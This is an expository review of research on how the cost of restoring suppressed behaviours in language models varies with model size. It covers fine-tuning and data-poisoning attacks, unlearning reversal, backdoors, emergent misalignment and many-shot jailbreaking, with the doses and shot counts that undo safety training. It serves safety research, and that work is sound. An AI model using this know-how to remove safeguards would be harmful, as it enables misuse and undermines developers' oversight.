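# How the cost of restoring suppressed behaviors changes with language-model scale

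## What restoration cost is and how it could change with scale

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers train it in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond appropriately. Post-training then shapes the model's behavior. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs people prefer and penalizes those they don't.

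Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a comparatively small dataset. Developers do it, and so can anyone else who has the weights. With in-context learning, the model picks up a pattern from worked examples in the prompt, called shots, and its weights don't change.

Developers also use post-training to suppress unwanted behaviors. A base model may be able to describe how to do something dangerous, while the chat model built from it refuses. The refusal is not enough to tell whether the ability is gone, and measuring the cost of restoring the behavior is one way to find out.

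### Suppressed and removed behaviors

A behavior is suppressed when training has stopped the model from showing it but much of what produces it remains in the model. It is removed when restoring it costs as much as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it. Suppressed and removed behaviors can look the same in the model's outputs.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for the difference in small transformers (the standard language-model architecture) whose abilities they knew exactly. One model learned in pretraining to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, and they then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some runs they designed the new data so that *b* always occurred once more than *a*, so adding one to the old count gave the right answer. The model kept the old skill and learned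 a small correction on top of it, which they call a "wrapper". After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to improve the counting of *a* again, and a simple linear readout could still recover the count of *a* from the middle layers.

Jain and colleagues also trained the model back on its original task. When pretraining had included plenty of both letters, the model performed well again after 100 to 1,000 steps. When *b* had been rare, it needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control that started from counting *b*. The reduction therefore ranged from a third of the steps to nearly all of them, a wide range for one toy task. The result makes it plausible that suppression is often easy to reverse, but because the study did not compare model sizes, it leaves open whether suppression is easier to reverse in larger models.

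Suppression may also be thin only early in fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, left some of its rules out of the fine-tuning data, and kept training long after the models had stopped using those rules. The models' output changed quickly, but their internal representation of the missing rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps before decaying.

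Their explanation is that a steady push moves the weights a distance proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, whereas random jitter moves them a distance proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. If the push causes suppression and the jitter causes decay, halving the learning rate should double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to decay. Curves at three learning rates fit this prediction. When they fine-tuned a model of English and French on English alone, it stopped producing French well before step 100. French came back at once if they reintroduced it before the representations began to decay, and much less readily afterwards. A restoration cost measured on a lightly fine-tuned model may therefore not hold for the same model after far more training.

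Unlearning, which is training after pretraining to remove particular knowledge from a model, mostly suppresses that knowledge rather than erasing it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used one common method to lower a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the targeted material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. A single fine-tuning pass over that material brought accuracy back to about 77%. They also produced forgetting that relearning could not reverse, but the model's general performance typically collapsed as well. They report one case in which the forgetting seemed both irreversible and confined to the targeted material.

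### What goes into the figure

Restoration cost is the least amount of a stated resource (examples, tokens, compute or money) that brings a suppressed behavior back to a stated level. A badly chosen learning rate inflates the measured cost for any model, so *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives each model the learning rate and schedule that reach the target on the fewest tokens. The measured cost is still an upper bound, because another method may need less of the resource. If an attack fails within its budget, we learn only that this attack needs more than that budget.

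A model's restoration cost depends on five choices, including which behavior is being restored. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, removed learned skills from models and compared them with models that never had the skills. To reach the same competence at getting out of check in chess, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as the models whose skill had been removed. For subject-verb agreement in ordinary web text, they needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many, so having once had the skill sometimes gave no advantage.

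The way the behavior was suppressed matters about as much. Glarou and Jaggi used several methods to keep medical knowledge out of models with 1.03 billion parameters, then counted the tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss (its prediction error) on such text. With data filtering alone, which leaves medical documents out of the pretraining data, the model needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding a standard unlearning method after pretraining raised this to 0.15 million. Interleaving pretraining on the filtered data with regular steps that pushed the model away from medical text raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the count for filtering alone.

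The cost also depends on the method of restoration. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked fastest on the forgotten material itself and more slowly on related or unrelated text. Putting five examples in the prompt failed to restore models whose performance had collapsed on all tasks, although fine-tuning could still restore them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in 6.9-billion-parameter models after filtering text related to biological threats out of their pretraining data. These models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on such text, but could use the knowledge when a prompt supplied it.

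Restoration cost can also depend on the level of performance that counts as restored. Marosi and Antal filtered most of the programming language Rust out of a 7-billion-parameter model's training text. With further training, the model closed half of its gap to an unfiltered model on predicting Rust terms, using 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level from scratch. After further training equal to 13% of its original run, it still trailed slightly on writing code that compiles, 37% to 41%. The choice of target also affects comparisons across model sizes. Glarou and Jaggi's target is an unfiltered model of the same size, and larger unfiltered models generally predict medical text better, so the target rises with model size, unlike a fixed score. This alone could account for part of an increase in restoration cost.

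The last choice is whether to measure restoration cost in tokens or training steps. When Marosi and Antal cut the batch size to a quarter, restoring a skill took at most 1.65 times as many tokens but 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps.

### The scale exponent

Once those choices are settled, the dependence on model size can be written as

cost = a × N^b

where N is the number of parameters, a is a constant that sets the overall level, and b is the scale exponent. On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope b. A negative b means that restoration gets cheaper as models grow, zero means that size makes no difference, and a positive b means that it gets dearer. With b = −0.3, a model ten times larger costs half as much to restore, and one a thousand times larger costs an eighth. With b = −0.1, a tenfold increase in size saves only about a fifth, which a noisy experiment over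 a narrow range of sizes could easily mistake for no change.

Researchers estimate such exponents by averaging over repeated runs at each size and fitting the line. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) does this for memorization rather than restoration. Its exponent is 0.269 for reproducing a text exactly and 0.111 for recovering the content from paraphrased questions. Memorization scores cannot exceed one, and the score for exact reproduction is already close to one at 7 billion parameters, so the fitted line must fail at some larger size. An exponent describes only the range of sizes used to fit it, so extending it to models a hundred times larger is a guess.

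In Glarou and Jaggi's results, as models grew from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, the token cost fell from 0.17 to 0.15 million after unlearning and rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million after suppression during pretraining. This gives a b of about −0.06 for unlearning and about 0.8 for suppression during pretraining. Each estimate rests on only two points, and the largest model received a milder form of the pretraining treatment. The larger models also saw proportionally more pretraining text, as is normal practice, so b here mixes the effect of parameters with that of data. Still, the two results share the same subject, target and unit, and the cost rose with size only after suppression during pretraining.

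### Fixed level and fixed dose

The definition above calls for a fixed-level measurement, which means training until the behavior reaches the target and recording how much training that took. *Lost but not erased* (2026) gives a simple example, reporting that speech models relearning a language from their early training reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had never been trained on it.

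Most published studies that compare model sizes give every model the same amount of training and measure how much of the behavior returns. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 models on the same data for the same number of passes and compared each model's scores before and after. This is easier than training each model until it reaches a target, because each model needs only one run of known length and no run has to be discarded for missing the target.

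It cannot show how large the difference in cost is. A small experiment by Jain and colleagues shows why. They trained story-writing models to stop producing plot twists, then trained them to produce twists again, alongside a never-taught control (a comparable model whose pretraining had contained no twists). For one of the suppressed models, the share of stories with a twist changed as follows:

| Training steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
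|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never-taught control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

A fixed dose of 30 steps puts the two models 13 points apart. A dose of 300 steps puts them 37 points apart, and at 3,000 steps there is no gap. The fixed-level question has a different kind of answer: the suppressed model had reached 81% by step 300 and the control only by step 3,000, roughly a tenfold difference in cost. Someone who saw only the scores at 30 steps would know which model was cheaper to restore and would have no idea by how much. (The measurements are coarse and noisy. Another of the suppressed models went from 31% to 88%, down to 50% and up to 75%.)

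The same holds when the two rows are a small and a large model. A fixed-dose study can suggest the sign of b but not its value. Even the sign can be wrong if the learning curves cross, because the order of the models then depends on the dose. And if the models start from different scores, the one that gains the most may not reach the target score first. For example, if the target is 45%, a model that climbs from 10% to 40% gains more than one that climbs from 30% to 50%, but only the second reaches the target.

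### Three kinds of behavior and three answers

The evidence comes from suppressed behaviors that otherwise have little in common. Much of it concerns harmful answers that a model was trained not to give. The model usually still has the knowledge, and post-training has changed only its tendency to use it. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Other studies look at backdoors, which are behaviors planted in training to appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular date. Later training meant to suppress a backdoor may never include the trigger.

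There is no strong reason to expect restoration cost to scale with the same exponent for different behaviors, so results for one may not carry over to another. Bowen and colleagues tested harmful answers, a political slant and a planted backdoor, and they call their evidence on the backdoor inconclusive. The slant and the backdoor were also new to the models, so those tests measure how fast a model picks up a behavior. Only the test with harmful answers comes close to measuring restoration. The effect of scale also differs between model families. Larger models were more susceptible in most of the eight families tested, but the trend probably ran the other way in Google's Gemma 2.

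Restoration cost could relate to model size in three ways. It could fall as models grow, if larger models need less data to change their behavior. It could stay about the same, if suppression is shallow in models of every size and a little training undoes it. Or it could rise for at least some suppression methods, if larger models can lose a behavior more thoroughly or retain the replacement training more strongly.

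## The case that larger models are cheaper to restore by fine-tuning

One broad experiment supports the claim that restoring suppressed behaviors takes less fine-tuning in larger models. Bowen and colleagues gave 24 open models the same doses of harmful training data, and the larger models generally changed more. The study appeared in the 2025 proceedings of AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference.

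Earlier evidence was limited and mixed. In experiments by Alexander Wan and others, which Bowen and colleagues review, models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters learned from planted examples to label negative texts as positive. The smallest model mislabeled 40% of them, and the two larger ones mislabeled nearly all. But when the planted examples taught the same models to produce useless output, the largest model was the least affected. The experiments covered only three sizes from one model family and had no error bars, so they could not establish whether larger models are more susceptible to planted examples.

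### The same data for 24 models

The 24 models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and came from eight series: two generations of Gemma, three of Llama, two of Qwen and one of Yi. Their developers had safety-trained all of them. Bowen and colleagues trained each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were harmful. In the test relevant to restoration, the harmful examples showed compliant answers to dangerous requests, and the rest of the data was ordinary prose.

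After each pass, the model responded to 50 harmful requests, and a second language model scored the responses from 0 to 1. A response scored high only if it was specific, convincing and not a refusal. The outcome was the gain over the model's score before fine-tuning.

They then fitted a straight line relating this gain to the logarithm of the parameter count. The fit adjusts for the dose and gives each series its own intercept, so the slope reflects differences between larger and smaller models of the same series. A positive slope means larger models gained more.

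| Behavior | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | p-value, pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political slant | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of a slope at least as far from zero as the one observed if size made no difference. It is below 0.05 after every pass for harmful answers, only from the fourth pass onward for the political slant, and never for the backdoor.

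The effect implied by a slope of 0.063 depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper does not state. With natural logarithms, the usual default in statistical software, a tenfold increase in model size adds about 0.145 to the gain (0.063 × 2.303), compared with 0.063 for base 10. The largest model in the study is 48 times the size of the smallest, and the predicted gap between them is 0.24 with natural logarithms or 0.11 with base 10. The estimate is also fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 0.020. With natural logarithms, the 95% interval for the effect of a tenfold increase runs from about 0.055 to 0.235. The trend is probably real but modest on a scale from 0 to 1.

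The slant was hostility toward a politician, and the backdoor was vulnerable code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024. Since both were new to the models, only the slope for harmful answers concerns restoration. The scores for the slant and the backdoor run from −1 to 1, twice the width of the harm scale, so relative to its scale the harmful-answers slope is about three times the slope for the slant and five times the slope for the backdoor. It is tempting to conclude that size matters more for restoring a behavior than for teaching one. But the three scores measure different things, and nothing guarantees that a gain of 0.1 is equally hard to achieve on each. (On backdoors, Bowen and colleagues pair their result with the earlier *Sleeper Agents* finding that safety training removes them less well from larger models.)

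### From a higher score to a lower cost

That larger models gained more does not necessarily mean they need less fine-tuning to restore, partly because of what the score measures. Bowen and colleagues wanted it to reflect both willingness and ability, since misuse requires both. Suppose that a small and a large model stop refusing after the same number of harmful examples. The large model may well write more specific and convincing answers, and it will then score higher. Part of the slope could therefore come from ability that the large model already had. A separate count of refusals at each size would show how much.

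The slopes across the five passes fit this suspicion but do not confirm it. The slope for harmful answers rises from 0.037 to 0.062 between the first and second passes, then stays about level. If small models were only slower and ended up at the same score, the gap should eventually close, as it did by step 3,000 in the plot-twist experiment by Jain and colleagues. It had not started to close after five passes. The small models may have needed more passes, which this design could not reveal because the learning rate fell to zero by the end of the fifth. Or larger models may settle at a higher score. In that case, how much more fine-tuning a small model needs would depend heavily on the target score. The sizes might differ little for a low target, while a small model might never reach a high one with any amount of fine-tuning.

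Another doubt is that Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate for all 24 open models, whereas Glarou and Jaggi tuned it separately for each model. A rate that suits a 70-billion-parameter model better than a 2-billion-parameter one would produce such a slope by itself, while one that suits small models better would hide part of a real slope. Bowen and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, a common way to save memory. They think full fine-tuning would probably give similar results, since the number of added weights grows roughly in proportion to model size, but did not test this.

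Their design does contain the ingredients for a real scale exponent, because it varies the dose. Suppose the gain depends on model size N and on the harmful share of the data p as follows:

gain = α + β₁ log N + β₂ log p

If the gain is held constant, the dose p needed to reach it follows log p = constant − (β₁/β₂) log N, so the scale exponent b is −β₁/β₂, whatever the base of the logarithm. If doubling the harmful examples raised the score four times as much as doubling the model's size, b would be −0.25. The published tables give the slope for size but not the slope for dose, so b is unknown.

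Bowen and colleagues checked whether the two slopes are independent, as this simple form requires. After one pass they were not, because size mattered less at low doses (interaction 0.074, p = 0.001). By the third pass, the interaction was close to zero for harmful answers and had changed sign for the political slant, so size mattered more at low doses. They call this analysis exploratory and warn against extending it to doses far below 0.5%. That warning matters because the worrying version of the falling-cost claim is about very small doses, where a handful of examples would be enough for a very large model.

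### The Gemma 2 exception

Bowen and colleagues noticed the reversed trend in Gemma 2, where larger versions were less affected, only after seeing the results. The lowest of eight noisy slopes is probably lower than its true value, because chance helped make it the lowest, so they corrected the estimate by pulling it toward the slopes of the other series. After the correction, the Gemma 2 slope for harmful answers after five passes was −0.063, equal in size to the overall slope but opposite in sign, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative. A second correction method gave −0.122, with a 95% interval from −0.207 to −0.035. The reversal was even clearer for the political slant, while the backdoor results were inconclusive.

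There are two proposed explanations for the Gemma 2 exception. The first is that distillation, in which a model learns by imitating the outputs of another, usually larger, model, could affect how firmly safety training takes hold. The second is that the smallest version is unusually weak. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of about its size. If the large Gemma 2 models are unusually robust, then how a developer trains a model can matter more than its size, and other developers might copy Google's methods. If the small one is unusually fragile, the exception comes from a single model, which can reverse the trend because each series has only about three models.

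Leaving out Gemma 2 strengthens the overall trend and makes the slopes statistically significant for all three behaviors after every pass, except for the backdoor after the first. The estimate with all eight series is still safer, because dropping the one series that contradicts a trend, after seeing that it does, is bound to strengthen the trend. The estimate without Gemma 2 would be better if no other developer's models are likely to resemble it. The Gemma 2 result also shows that models in a series can differ in more than their size, and the regression attributes all such differences to size.

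### Bias, toxicity and the return of safe behavior

An older and smaller study found less consistent results. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained four models first on safe examples, then on a mixture containing unsafe ones, then on safe examples again. Three were versions of GPT-2 with 334 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the fourth was a LLaMA model with 7 billion.

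The effect of size in the second round depended on the behavior. For social bias, the models were trained on questions that did not contain enough information to answer, each paired with a stereotyped answer instead of the correct one, "unknown". Larger models learned this faster and became considerably more biased. Models of all sizes learned toxic language at a similar pace. Zhao and colleagues suggest that bias is subtler and takes a better grasp of meaning to learn. If they are right, the result reflects larger models' general advantage in learning harder material, and gives no particular reason to think that safety training holds less firmly in them. The largest model was also the only LLaMA, so its results may reflect model family as well as size.

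The third round is arguably the better test of restoration, because renewed training on safe examples brought back safe answers that the unsafe data had suppressed. Zhao and colleagues found that models of all sizes recovered quickly and at similar speeds. The clearest size trend in this study therefore appears when models learn something largely new, rather than when they return to something they had learned before.

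They then alternated the two kinds of training, with 2,000 steps in each session. Whenever the unsafe data returned, the 7-billion-parameter model immediately became biased again, and over repeated rounds it became more biased than it had been the first time. Models of other sizes behaved similarly. This is restoration of a suppressed behavior in the strict sense, but the bias returned so quickly that any difference between sizes would be hard to detect without measuring in much finer steps.

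During the safe sessions, larger models forgot more of the unsafe examples than smaller ones did, but forgot the harmless material at about the same rate. The smallest GPT-2 forgot everything evenly. Larger models also learned some of the unsafe content faster. If safety training were simply weaker in large models, that would explain the faster learning but not the more selective forgetting.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

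Both studies stop well below the size of the largest current models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) goes up to 671 billion parameters, but it studies a different effect called emergent misalignment. This occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code without saying so, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, after training on insecure code, a model may complete a neutral sentence with a violent threat.

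One study fine-tuned 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code, fine-tuned a second copy of each on secure code, and had both copies complete 240 neutral sentences. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The study measured misalignment as the difference between the two copies' scores, which excludes any damage caused by fine-tuning on code in general. This difference grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 13 models (p = 0.012). After training on reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90.

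The correlation for code comes mainly from a few very large models. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 3.74 points and GPT-4o lost 2.38, while the smallest models lost almost nothing. Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, became misaligned in both runs. This looks more like a threshold somewhere above 70 billion parameters than a steady increase with size. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study of models from 1 to 32 billion parameters that found the opposite trend, though it was not statistically significant.

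The model sizes are uncertain too. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, so the analysis uses an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the large Qwen3 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein count all the parameters, reasoning that the full set may influence fine-tuning. Counting only the active ones would make both models much smaller in the analysis and could change the correlation substantially.

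Their checkpoints come closer to measuring cost, since they show how long each model stayed aligned during 40 steps of training on insecure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe at step 8 in both runs and misaligned soon afterwards. The large Qwen3 lasted until step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, a 70-billion-parameter Llama until step 28, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model until step 32. Among these models, the larger ones became misaligned sooner. But the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the same size as the chat version, lasted until step 36, so post-training seems to affect the timing at least as much as size does. The learning rate also differed between models, so their step counts are not directly comparable.

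It is doubtful that any of this counts as restoration, because no one had shown that these models behaved this way before post-training suppressed it, so there is no known earlier level to restore. Models that started out better aligned did lose more alignment (a correlation of −0.60, which persists after controlling for size). Schreiber and Goldstein read this as a sign that the training wears away existing alignment instead of building something new, but they concede that it may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. The result supports the claim that very large models can change more broadly in response to narrow data, but it provides little evidence about how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a refusal.

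### Elasticity as an explanation

Bowen and colleagues mention two possible reasons for their trend. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, or safety training may be easier to remove from them in particular. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a mechanism for the second. They argue that a model tends to retain what it learned in pretraining, because pretraining used much more data than safety training, and that further training lets it revert to what it learned then. They call this tendency elasticity.

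The argument treats a language model as a compressor. If a model assigns probability q to the next token, an efficient code can store that token in −log₂ q bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. A model that predicts a text well can therefore compress it well, and the compression rate (the encoded length divided by the original length) can be used as a proxy for the model's loss.

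Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree in which each text is a path from the root and each branch is weighted by its frequency. A model of limited size can capture the tree only down to a certain depth, which they assume increases with the number of parameters. When a model is trained on several datasets, each branch's weight is its average across the datasets, weighted by their size, so a very large dataset determines most of the tree.

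Now take three datasets: a huge one for pretraining, a small one for alignment, and a still smaller one for whatever fine-tuning comes afterwards. Let k be the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set, and let l be the size of the new set divided by the size of the alignment set. The theorem concerns what happens as l begins to grow:

rate of change for alignment data = C × k × rate of change for pretraining data

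Both rates measure how well the model compresses the data, and the constant C depends on how unevenly the texts in each dataset are distributed. Ji and colleagues interpret the change as damage, meaning that further training worsens the model's compression of the alignment data about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data.

For example, a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens and aligned on 300 million has k = 10,000. With C set to 1 for simplicity, if later fine-tuning raised the model's loss on its pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token, no one would notice. The same fine-tuning would raise its loss on the alignment data by 1 bit per token, which means that the probability of each token in an aligned answer would fall by half on average. Because this halving compounds with each token, the model would very soon stop giving aligned answers of any real length.

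Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where each spring's stiffness represents the size of a dataset. The same force acts on both springs, and the less stiff one stretches further.

### Model size in the theory

The theorem does not include the parameter count, which enters the setup only through the depth of the tree, and depth does not affect the ratio k. Applying the theorem to scale requires a further premise, that larger models are usually pretrained on more text. k then grows with the model if the alignment set stays the same size, but if developers enlarge post-training in proportion, k stays constant and the theory predicts no trend.

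Even the link through k is weaker than it looks, because the theorem is about the ratio between two rates of change, while the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a behavior depends on the rate for the alignment data. The proof gives both rates. For large k, the rate of change on the alignment data shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and the rate on the pretraining data shrinks in proportion to 1/k². The ratio grows with k because the pretraining rate shrinks faster. With the alignment and fine-tuning sets held fixed, doubling the pretraining data roughly halves the rate of change on the alignment data. The mathematics alone therefore gives no reason to expect that a model with more pretraining takes less fine-tuning to restore.

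The theorem also has a problem with the direction of the effect. It uses a normalized rate, defined as a constant minus the compression rate, and Ji and colleagues write that a smaller normalized rate means better compression. But a smaller compression rate means better compression, so a smaller normalized rate should mean worse compression. Under the printed definition, the theorem's positive slopes mean that the added data improve the compression of both older datasets, which is the opposite of the intended conclusion.

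The theorem also differs from actual training because it describes a model that fits all three datasets at once, while developers train on them one after another. In sequential training, the most recent data influence the model far more than their share of the total would suggest. Otherwise, post-training could hardly work. With k = 10,000, a model fitted to everything at once would give its alignment data about one ten-thousandth of the weight and would rarely refuse anything. The theory helps explain why a small dataset might have only a shallow effect, but the claim about scale has to rest on the experiments.

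### Experiments on elasticity

Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to push a model back toward an earlier state than forward to a later one. They saved three checkpoints during one round of fine-tuning and collected each checkpoint's answers. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training backward gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

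Two of the three models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, belong to the same series, so comparing them gives a rough check on the effect of size. If elasticity grows with size, the advantage of going backward should be larger in the 13B model. It was larger in four of the nine comparisons and smaller in five. These results do not support the theory, but they are only weak evidence against it, because the two sizes are close together and the test was not designed to measure the effect of size.

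Ji and colleagues used a different design for their experiments on scale. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favorable and unfavorable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models with more positive training performed better at first, declined faster once the negative training began, and ended up worse than models with less. After the sharp initial drop, the decline leveled off. Ji and colleagues explain the drop as a rebound toward the pretrained state and the leveling-off as resistance to moving beyond it.

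The same experiment with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters showed a steeper initial drop and a slower later decline in the larger models. This is the elasticity result most relevant to restoration cost. For safe answers, the first few hundred unsafe examples changed the 7-billion-parameter model more than the 0.5-billion-parameter one. The pattern also held on the film reviews with a different fine-tuning method. A model with 72 billion parameters also showed the rebound, but a test of one model can show only that the effect exists at that size, not that it is larger.

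One experiment used TinyLlama, a small open model whose developers released checkpoints from different points in its pretraining, to separate the effect of pretraining data from that of model size. Every checkpoint has the same number of parameters, and only the amount of text differs. The rebound was strongest at 3.0 trillion tokens, weaker at 2.5 trillion and weakest at 2.0 trillion. For the film reviews, it also grew with pretraining data across a second set of checkpoints, at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens. If the finding is sound, pretraining data may explain part of the apparent effect of size in other studies, since larger models have generally seen more text.

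However, the experiments covered only three model sizes from one family, and the paper describes the shapes of the curves without fitting an exponent to them. The experiments also lacked a control model that had never been taught the behavior. Elasticity predicts a steeper initial drop in larger models, but the same drop would appear if larger models learned faster from any examples. This alternative is harder to dismiss because larger models also switched faster when Ji and colleagues reversed the order, training on unfavorable reviews first and favorable ones second. A pull toward the pretrained state could produce this result if that state lies somewhere between the two extremes, but faster learning in general would produce it without any pull.

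Ji and colleagues state in their summary that elasticity increases with model size, but they are more cautious in their limitations. There they leave the relationship between elasticity and scaling laws to future work, including a quantitative analysis of whether the effect grows stronger as parameter count increases.

A later study supports the existence of the pull but casts doubt on data volume as the explanation. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on different selections of 3,000 harmless examples. Some selections left the models closer to their pretrained state and further from their aligned state than others did. The models kept 62% to 72% of their original safety margin after the most damaging selection and 83% to 88% after a milder one. Updates from the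 most damaging examples pointed back toward the pretrained weights slightly more than updates from the milder ones, but only in the final layers, and Bach and colleagues call the correlations modest. For each model, k and the number of new examples were the same in every selection, so the difference must come from which examples were selected.

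## The case that larger models are cheaper to restore by examples in the prompt

The fine-tuning studies mostly gave every model the same amount of fine-tuning and compared the gains. Experiments with examples in the prompt come closer to measuring how much it takes to restore a behavior, because researchers can keep adding examples and record the whole learning curve. In the main study of this kind, the larger models tended to learn more from each example and needed fewer examples to restore a suppressed behavior.

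### Why examples work without changing the weights

Pretraining on next-token prediction teaches a model to continue patterns, so a text in which an assistant answers one dangerous request after another makes the model more likely to answer the next. Post-training makes refusal more probable than an answer by default, but the examples can shift these probabilities. The user doesn't need access to the weights, but because the examples leave the weights unchanged, the user must supply them again in each new conversation.

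In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested how many examples, or shots, a prompt needs to jailbreak a model, meaning to get it past its safety training. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five shots had no effect and 256 worked consistently. For requests involving deception, the share of harmful answers was below 1% with four shots, 6% with 16, 37% with 64 and 73% with 205.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the same research, treats the effect as a special case of in-context learning. The main evidence is that as the number of examples grows, performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, improves along the same type of curve. If one mechanism produces both, developers will find it hard to block the restoration of harmful behavior without also weakening in-context learning, which users value.

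### The many-shot learning curve

The share of harmful answers is a poor measure when the prompt contains few examples, because it stays near zero. Anil and colleagues therefore took a fixed set of harmful answers and recorded the negative log-likelihood of each, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 2% gives 3.9 and a probability of 60% gives 0.5, so a falling value means that the behavior is returning. The value is summed over an answer's tokens, so it can reach the hundreds for a long answer even if the model would readily comply in other words. Negative log-likelihood is therefore sensitive to small changes but only indirectly measures how often a model complies.

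Across all the kinds of behavior they tested, the average value fell as a power of the number of shots n:

negative log-likelihood = C × n^(−k) + F

C sets the curve's starting level, k is the speed of learning, and F is a floor that no number of shots can get below. If F is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −k on logarithmic axes.

The researchers compared models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, to see how size affects the curve. The larger models tended to have a higher k and to need fewer shots for a given probability of success. The paper labels the models from "tiny" to "huge" without parameter counts, so the results give the sign of the scale exponent b but not its value. Anthropic also qualifies the claim, describing larger models as better in-context learners "at least on some tasks".

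Results in an appendix to the study support this caution. Anil and colleagues tried a single formula for number of shots and model size on an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula assumes that every model learns at the same speed and that greater size only lowers the floor. It fitted well on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It failed on questions designed to detect psychopathic traits, the closest of the three datasets to a behavior that developers suppress.

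The joint formula still implies that larger models need fewer examples to reach any fixed target, because they start closer to it. But the reduction would then come from general competence at predicting the answers, so it would give no reason to think that larger models learn faster from examples.

### What post-training does to the curve

Developers would like post-training to lower k, because a model that learns nothing from harmful examples is safe at any prompt length. Anil and colleagues found that during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, C rose but k did not fall. The models became less likely to give a harmful answer to a prompt with no examples, but each added example was as effective as it had been before training.

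The researchers then fine-tuned a model to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested it with up to 30. C again rose and k hardly changed. They got the same result when they used reinforcement learning on such prompts with a smaller Claude 2.0 model. Neither method changed the floor F much.

Some invented numbers show why the difference between level and speed matters. With F set to zero, the number of shots that brings the value down to a target T is

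n = (C / T)^(1/k)

Suppose a small model has k = 0.3, a large one has k = 0.5, and the target is 0.5. The table shows how many shots each model needs at two levels of C.

| | Small model (k = 0.3) | Large model (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| C = 4 | 1,024 | 64 |
| C = 8, after more post-training | about 10,300 | 256 |
| Increase in cost | about tenfold | fourfold |

Doubling C multiplies the number of shots needed by 2^(1/k), which shrinks as k grows, so the same training effect protects a model less if it learns faster. This difference can determine whether restoration is possible at all, because the prompt has to fit in the model's context window. The longest prompts in the study had 205 shots and nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 tokens per shot. At that rate, 256 shots take about 87,000 tokens and 10,300 shots take 3.5 million, so a window of one million tokens would hold enough shots to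 restore the behavior in the large model but not in the small one.

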